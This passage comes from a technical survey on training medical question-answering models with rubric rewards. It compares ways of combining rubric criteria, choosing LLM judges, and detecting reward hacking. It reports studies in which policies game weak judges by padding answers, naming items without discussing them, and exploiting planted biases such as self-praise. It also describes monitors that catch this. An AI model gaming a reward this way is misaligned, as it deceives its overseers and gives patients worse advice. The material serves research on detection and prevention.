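$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j.$$

In the fever rubric, making the referral adds 3/12, or 0.25, to the reward under the weighted sum. With grouping, it adds 0.34 on average if the policy already meets each of the other two criteria in the group 90% of the time, but only 0.04 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards a policy much more for meeting the last unmet criterion in a group than for meeting the first. A policy that handles urgency badly in every respect may gain more by polishing its advice on comfort.

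Large groups of criteria can also leave the policy without a training signal. If an answer meets each of five independent criteria half the time, it meets all five only 3% of the time. About 78% of sets of eight answers would then contain no complete success, so the group of criteria would give GRPO no signal on those sets. With three criteria, the figure would be 34%. Real criteria tend to hold or fail together, which makes complete success more common than this. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends that a reward for GRPO should differ whenever answers differ in quality and should not reduce partial credit to pass or fail. This supports using small groups or giving graded credit within each group.

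### Discounts and training on one class at a time

Some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. Advice about what to tell emergency staff is of little use in an answer that never recommends emergency care. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record these dependencies in advance and discount a criterion when the one it depends on fails. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

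$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if $i$ doesn't apply at all without $j$, as with a penalty for leaving out medical caveats when the answer gives no medical advice. Suppose the judge scores the advice about emergency staff at 0.9 and the recommendation of emergency care at only 0.1. With a strong dependency, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

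Lv and colleagues trained two small models three times with each rule, changing nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 on 500 HealthBench conversations when trained with the plain weighted sum, 62.9 with the discounts, and 54.6 with a strict version that removed all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite failed. They suggest that the strict version removed deserved credit when the judge made a mistake. Randomly rearranging the dependencies gave 55.8, so the improvement came from the specific dependencies.

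Lv and colleagues achieved about half of the improvement with a simpler change, writing each condition into the text of the criterion and keeping the plain sum. This raised the average over three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the discounts. All these benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so the results provide little evidence about faults that a rubric omits. The method also can't represent alternatives, such as either asking the baby's age or giving advice for each age.

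In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort all criteria into five classes (accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication) and train on one class at a time instead of combining all the criteria into a single total. Within each class, the reward is a weighted sum. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, this raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.690 to 0.716 and the scores of models of three other sizes by 0.011 to 0.026.

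Lan and colleagues attribute this to variance. Averaging the classes made the rewards of 16 answers to the same prompt more alike, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the rewards. The order of the classes also affected the results. The method is poorly suited to safety requirements because the policy isn't penalized for omitting a referral while it trains on communication.

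Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, which treats each verdict as evidence of an answer's underlying quality. In the standard two-parameter model, the probability that an answer of quality θ meets criterion $k$ is

$$P(z_k = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(\theta - b_k)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_k$ measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad. A second model predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

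For a given rubric, however, the estimate of θ depends on the verdicts only through another weighted sum, $\sum_k a_k z_k$, so an answer can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. The weights reflect how informative each criterion is about general quality, so a criterion that checks for a referral would get almost no weight if good and bad answers omitted the referral equally often.

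### One overall score from a judge that sees the criteria

A team can also have the judge consider all the criteria and give one overall score, as Gunjal and colleagues did for one of their rewards. The team then doesn't need to set weights by hand, and the judge can give a missing referral more weight than eight minor points. However, nobody can check how the judge weighed the criteria.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares the two approaches in medical training. After 200 steps, training with the weighted-sum reward gave a higher score on HealthBench Hard than training with the overall score (56.2 compared with 50.5). Adjusting for length reversed the order, with 3.8 for the weighted sum and 31.9 for the overall score. The order also reversed on HealthBench Professional, where the weighted sum scored 68.3 and the overall score 64.1 before the adjustment, and 44.6 and 53.5 after it.

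The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote answers about twice as long as the policy trained on an overall score, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9%. The developers suggest that an overall score stops rising once further points in an answer no longer change the judge's assessment, while a weighted sum rises with each additional criterion met. They chose the overall score. The steep length adjustment on HealthBench Hard determines which policy scores higher there, so it matters whether the longer answers are actually worse for the user.

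### The ProRubric experiments

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) offers some reason to doubt that the combining rule matters. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from different weightings or from a hierarchical score. But it scored a fixed set of answers, whereas in training the rule can change which answers the policy gives.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this in training. The researchers trained the models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no drift penalty. Each medical prompt came with about 30 criteria. The model Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the final ones. They repeated each main training run three times.

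They measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians approved and which were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear enough for the user to act on.

Training the 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment with the smaller model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

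When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model's medical answers in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, did so in 94%. On the consensus prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

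ProRubric, the study's own method, sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups. A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The judge then considers each group's criteria together and gives one overall verdict, instead of combining separate verdicts with a formula.

In one example, about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria were combined into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that misses the emergency can still receive 75% of the reward.

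#### Editing answers before training

Before any training, the researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
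| Partly satisfy a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one extra item and still gain about 6 points. The other rewards give far fewer points for naming an item, and two of them penalise the needless test heavily. But none of the four deducts much for deleting the key recommendation, and under ProRubric, naming an item is enough to offset the loss. One possible reason the deduction is small is that the base model's answers often failed the relevant group already, so they had few points left to lose.

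#### What each control changed

The researchers then trained the smaller model on variants of the reward:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Overall score over the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
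| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
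| Weighted sum, drift penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, drift penalty 0.005 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
| ProRubric, drift penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, drift penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score over the same checklist recovered 10.7 points, as much as ProRubric did, and did slightly better than ProRubric in the larger model (47.6 compared with 45.8). The overall score needs no groups, rewriting or failure clauses. It also did much better than the weighted sum, which used the same criteria. Apart from the weights, the two methods differ only in whether the judge scores the answer as a whole or each criterion separately.

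Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, but this was a mild change because those criteria made up only 13.5% of the total. The researchers also removed the weight of duplicate and formatting criteria. If the original weights were equal, both changes together would give the critical criteria about 38% of the positive weight, so the lesser criteria combined could still outweigh them.

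The researchers conclude from the run with a halved length limit that length is not the cause. But the answers in that run were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so length may still be a cause. Every run in the table with answers under 5,000 characters scored at least 48 for appropriateness, and every trained model above that length scored below 37. The runs with short answers used a strong drift penalty, which also kept the policy close to the base model in other ways, so the effects of length and drift are hard to separate.

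A better test limited both policies to 2,048 tokens when answering. In rubric-free judging, ProRubric's medical answers won 83% of decided pairs against those from the weighted sum, so length does not fully explain the difference.

The prompts and data were not the cause either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate sample answers supplied with the same rubric collection, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. This simple method did better than every reinforcement-learning variant on the held-out criteria, but it did worse on other tests, losing 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

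#### Why ProRubric stays below the base model

ProRubric's 36.8 is still 17.3 points below the base model. The researchers attribute this to the reward still being a sum over groups, so extra material still raises it. Adding correct but unrequested content to answers raised the weighted-sum reward by 22.7 points in medicine, while the share of answers that passed a separate check for unnecessary material fell by 25 points.

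A checklist of 30 points requires a long answer however the reward combines them, which is a more likely reason for the gap than compensation between groups. Compensation can't fully explain the gap, because the version with a single group, where it is impossible, still reached only 36.9. That version also shows a drawback of large groups, since in about two-thirds of its sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward.

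The researchers tried adding one criterion, which requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall score. Coverage did not fall with the weighted sum or ProRubric. The researchers don't count this addition as part of their method, because the new criterion is nearly the same as the held-out ones. Still, the gains show that the problem comes partly from what the rubric omits.

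#### Medicine compared with other domains

The study also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare domains, the judge applied four general criteria to 200 answers in each: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how two of the edits changed the weighted-sum reward before training:

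| Domain | Change after weighted sum | Change after ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The damage was greatest in medicine, where the rubrics were also the easiest to satisfy by merely mentioning things. Many science criteria require a specific derivation, so naming a concept isn't enough, and 195 of 300 edits of this kind left the science reward unchanged. The science policy instead added real but unrequested material. In science, the overall score and plain grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the overall score is not always an adequate substitute.

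Writing improved even though its rubrics also rewarded extra material, and the researchers leave the reason open. The domains differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, with an average of 7.5 criteria for science questions and 27 to 32 for the others, so four domains are too few to show which difference matters. A weighted sum also suits some tasks, such as ResearchQA, where a good answer covers a field broadly. It scored 62.9 there, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric.

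#### How far to trust the scores

Only language models scored the trained policies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria slightly less than physicians agree with one another (macro-F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), and it does worst on complex responses. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, though using groups written by another model changed appropriateness by less than 2 points.

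The weighted sum also did harm when scored by other judges, but the size of the harm varied. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points under a judge from the same family as the training judge, instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna scored the base model at 33.7 and the weighted sum at 14.4. It scored ProRubric at 20.3, slightly below the overall score (21.6) and plain grouping (22.4). When judging medical answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the base model over ProRubric in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%. The evidence that ProRubric beats the weighted sum is therefore much stronger than any evidence that it improves on the base model.

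## Choosing the judge and noticing when scores rise while answers get worse

The combining rules in the last section all assume the judge's verdicts are correct. But a policy can earn more reward because the judge passes criteria that its answers don't meet. It can also meet more of the listed criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A better judge fixes only the first problem, so a team needs to know which one it has. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

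### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They took the rubrics from RubricHub, a large model-written collection, and trained twice in each domain, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a common choice because it is cheap. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run.

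They then graded the policy's answers to new prompts with a reference panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics, weights and instructions as the training judge, so any difference between the panel's scores and the judge's comes from their verdicts. They also had the panel compare answers without seeing the rubrics, to look for faults in the rubrics themselves.

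Before training, they tested candidate judges on the base model's answers to 1,000 medical prompts:

| Judge | Agrees with the panel's majority | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

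A false positive is a criterion that the judge passes and the panel rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. The figures are shares of all verdicts, so each row adds up to about 100%. GPT-4o-mini did worse in science, where 19.8% of its verdicts were false positives.

Like the physicians' verdicts, these agreement rates need a baseline. In a separate sample of medical prompts, the base model's answers met about 30% of the rubric by weight, so a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. A rough estimate based on the same figure is that GPT-4o-mini marked about 15% of unmet criteria as met and about 23% of met criteria as unmet. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were about 7% and 11%.

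### Why false positives matter most

By this estimate, both judges mark met criteria as unmet more often than they mark unmet criteria as met. The second kind of error is still more dangerous in training, because a policy can learn to write answers that cause it.

If GPT-4o-mini's errors were random, meeting a criterion would raise the chance of a pass from 15% to 77%. The reward would be noisy but would still favour better answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verdicts and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

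A judge's errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the rubric requires answers to recommend urgent care for a feverish baby under three months, but the judge also passes answers that say only that "young babies need extra care". If 4% of the base model's answers contain this remark without the recommendation, a check before training finds false positives in 4% of answers. Training then makes the remark more common because it earns full credit. By the end, every answer may contain the remark without the recommendation, and the judge may wrongly pass them all, even though the judge hasn't changed.

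A false negative has a milder effect. If the judge rejects a correct referral because of unusual wording, the policy loses some reward and tends to shift to wording the judge accepts. The parent still gets the right advice. The main danger is that the judge rejects every version of the referral, so the policy never learns to give one.

Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Only 0.6% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% without the fault. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model didn't learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from similar controlled experiments that a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether training will slow down, stall or collapse.

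A second medical experiment shows how lopsided the errors can become. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to HealthBench Hard with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much per token. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini passed and the stronger judge failed 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. A constant difference in strictness would make the stronger judge's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

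### Testing a judge before a long run

A judge's agreement with a reference on a fixed set of answers does not reliably predict how it will perform in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger reference judge and used each to train chatbots on general requests. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately agreed with the reference slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But chatbots trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge eventually received lower scores from the reference judge, while those trained with the reasoning judge kept improving.

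Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the decline. The judge still gave one overall score. The reasoning judge's success was also partly illusory. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that a policy had learned to write answers that the reference judge overrated. A different model, used as a judge in a public benchmark, overrated them too.

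Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where they could compute the true reward. The model they trained explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action, and the researchers could work out which facts had determined each decision. One of their faulty judges checked whether an explanation cited enough facts to justify the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. Training against this judge raised the proxy reward to 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when three were enough. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87.

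The researchers could have predicted this failure with a test that required no training. They wrote explanations that were correct, incomplete or padded, and measured how often each judge preferred the worse of two. The judge that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and gave scores that were too high on average, which marked it as open to exploitation. In repeat experiments, the harm kept the same direction but varied in size, so researchers can use this kind of test to rule out a judge but not to predict how much harm it would do.

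A team choosing a judge for the fever prompts could first compare each candidate's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the policy's own answers, counting wrong passes on critical criteria separately from other errors. It could then run the same editing tests as for a reward model, such as adding irrelevant danger signs to an answer or weakening a referral to a hint. The team should then do a short trial run with each of the two best candidates and have clinicians grade the new answers. If the best judge is too expensive to grade every training answer, the team can train with a cheaper one and use the better one for regular checks, as Yang and colleagues did.

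### The exploitation rate

During training, a rising score from the training judge can mean that the answers are better, that the policy has found more of the judge's errors, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these by looking only at new credit. At each check, 25 training steps after the previous one, they list the criteria that the training judge passes now but failed last time. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

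$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}.$$

Suppose that since the last check, the judge has begun to pass four criteria on the fever prompt: the referral for babies under three months (weight 5), the danger signs (weight 3), and two points about comfort (weight 1 each). All three panel models reject the referral, two reject the danger signs, and none reject the points about comfort. Only the referral is rejected unanimously, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The unanimity rule is cautious, since the rate would be 80% if a majority were enough to reject a criterion.

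On 300 medical test prompts, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge, with no upward trend. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

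The rate's trend is easier to interpret than its level. The policy writes new answers at each check, so some criteria will pass for the first time by chance, and the rate would be above zero even if the policy had learned nothing. The rate can also rise because real progress slows. If the policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 points of undeserved credit, the rate is 40%. If the deserved credit later drops to 20 points, the rate rises to 67%, although the undeserved credit hasn't grown. The panel's score levelled off under the weak judge, so this may explain some of the rise.

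The policy trained with the strong judge also scored higher on HealthBench, as graded by GPT-4.1. The base model scored 21.4%. Under the weak judge, the policy reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was at 31.6% by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore reduced the policy's improvement but still left it above the base model on this measure.

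The panel consists of models and can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical experts on a separate set of about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge and 76.3 for the weak judge. By this test the panel was no better than the strong judge, so when the two disagreed, the panel may often have been wrong. The rate of 15% to 21% under the strong judge is therefore much less certain than the contrast with the weak judge. The researchers also trained only once in each setting.

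### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are illustrative, though the criterion about pregnancy comes from the study's rubrics:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an answer that meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Names at least two danger signs that need emergency care | Only trouble breathing |
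| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | A remark that fever can be more serious in young babies |
| Accepting a related claim in place of the required one | 29.4% | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy | A remark that anaemia is common in pregnancy |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently just produced more of the kinds of answers that both judges tended to overrate, without any exotic trick.

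The judges already had instructions to fail an answer that met only part of a criterion, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to help much. Splitting the criterion in two may help more. The judge could decide separately whether the answer advises urgent care and whether that advice covers babies under three months, and the answer would earn the points only if it met both criteria.

### The self-internalisation gap

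A panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. It uses the policy model's own probabilities to estimate how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

At each check, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt. The self-internalisation gap is the difference:

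$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{prompt and rubric}}.$$

Suppose the averages are −0.90 without the rubric and −0.60 with it. The gap is −0.30, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. If training brings the gap to −0.15, the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. If the gap then widens to −0.20, training has begun to move the policy away from them, and the team should consider stopping training and keeping the earlier version.

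This works only if the answers the policy writes with the rubric in view stay good throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1 throughout. The policy's answers without the rubric started at 0.25 and never scored above 0.38. So even the base model could meet most criteria when it saw them, and training only partly taught it to do so without seeing them.

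Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the training judge's score could not be used to find that peak, because it was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its highest value, while choosing the version with the highest training score would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

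Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because the policy's answers lengthened more under the weak judge, where the gap stalled, than under the strong judge, where it kept closing. But the rubric is the standard for this measure, so if it omits something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric leaves something out

This is what seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge. When panel members judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the base model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts, which played no part in training:

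| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the overall decline by more than half but did not eliminate it.

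The comparison without the rubric was not entirely neutral. Its instructions named the same five qualities and directed the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medicine, but it counts against the kind of answer that training had produced. The result was also much closer on HealthBench prompts, where the judges preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts with a majority winner. Clinicians might judge these answers differently, but none compared them.

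Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. The largest rise was in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

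One RubricHub rubric, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, shows how scores can rise while answers get worse. The question is only about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. The rubric's 16 criteria require the answer to use two synonyms for the condition at least twice each, and to include a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of anatomical factors. Two criteria call for a brief and focused answer, but no criterion penalises a false statement.

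Over the whole run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for required content also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, but a parent who acts on any one of those mistakes could still do harm.

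These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. A weighted sum that rewards every additional point could produce the same pattern, as the ProRubric experiments suggest. HealthBench's greater weight on things to avoid (22.5%) can't explain the smaller decline on its prompts, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. The most direct remedies to test are criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material, either included from the start or added as new faults appear during training.

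### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the biases. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it detected it. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined reward and also recorded the rubric score alone, so they could see when the two diverged.

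They planted four biases, one at a time, on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On HealthBench it began exploiting the warm closings at step 68, the favoured words at step 91 and self-praise only at step 460. It never exploited the format.

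The timing depended on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. Warm closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, but self-praise was less common in good answers. Rewarding good answers therefore discouraged self-praise at first, so the policy took longer to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, but the same order appeared in the instruction-following tasks.

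A bias that takes longer to appear can still do more harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with the favoured words and to 43.2 with the warm closings. With self-praise it fell to 36.1, and a team that checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed that bias.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent from a language model to find the onset from the training log, without the separate rubric score. It compared early answers with late ones, looked for features that had become more common, and narrowed down when the change began. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step in isolation missed three of the six cases, because a warm closing in a single answer is not suspicious. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the comparison doesn't show how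 often the agent would raise a false alarm.

A medical team could use the same method to test its checks. If the team plants a harmless bias in a short trial run and the checks don't detect it, they would probably miss a real one too.

### Warning signs and likely causes

Regular checks during a run should include a stronger judge's scores and comparisons by clinicians who haven't seen the rubric. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

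| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score on the same rubric stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the training judge's errors |
| The stronger judge rejects a growing share of newly passed criteria | The policy is exploiting more errors, or real improvement has run out |
| The self-internalisation gap stops closing or widens | Training no longer brings the policy closer to answers that meet the rubric |
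| Both judges' scores rise, but clinicians who haven't seen the rubric prefer earlier answers | The rubric omits something important, or the combining rule rewards excess |
| Scores for required content rise while scores for avoiding errors stay flat, and answers get longer | Too little of the reward depends on accuracy and relevance |
| Answers cite more facts or danger signs than the question needs, even if their length is stable | The judge rewards coverage and doesn't penalise padding |
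| The same phrase, heading or closing spreads through the high-scoring answers | The judge or a criterion rewards a surface feature |
| Several judges give high scores to answers that clinicians consider poor | The policy has found errors that the judges share |
| Most groups of answers to the same prompt receive identical rewards | The judge or rubric no longer distinguishes between answers, so training has little signal |

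## Revising the criteria as the model changes

A team writes criteria for the answers it has seen, but training then changes the answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric can be so strict early in training that every answer scores badly, and so easy later that nearly every answer scores well. When most answers to a prompt earn identical rewards, the rubric may have become too easy for the policy.

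### Criteria that stop separating answers

The pass rates below are illustrative and apply to the prompt "My baby has a fever". The last two columns show how often all eight answers in a group would get the same verdict, in which case the criterion has no effect on GRPO's update.

| Criterion | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after | Same verdict for all eight, before | Same verdict for all eight, after |
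|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | 90% | 99% | 43% | 92% |
| Names at least two danger signs | 50% | 97% | 1% | 78% |
| Advises urgent care for a baby under three months | 30% | 98% | 6% | 85% |
| Asks the baby's age | 5% | 60% | 66% | 2% |
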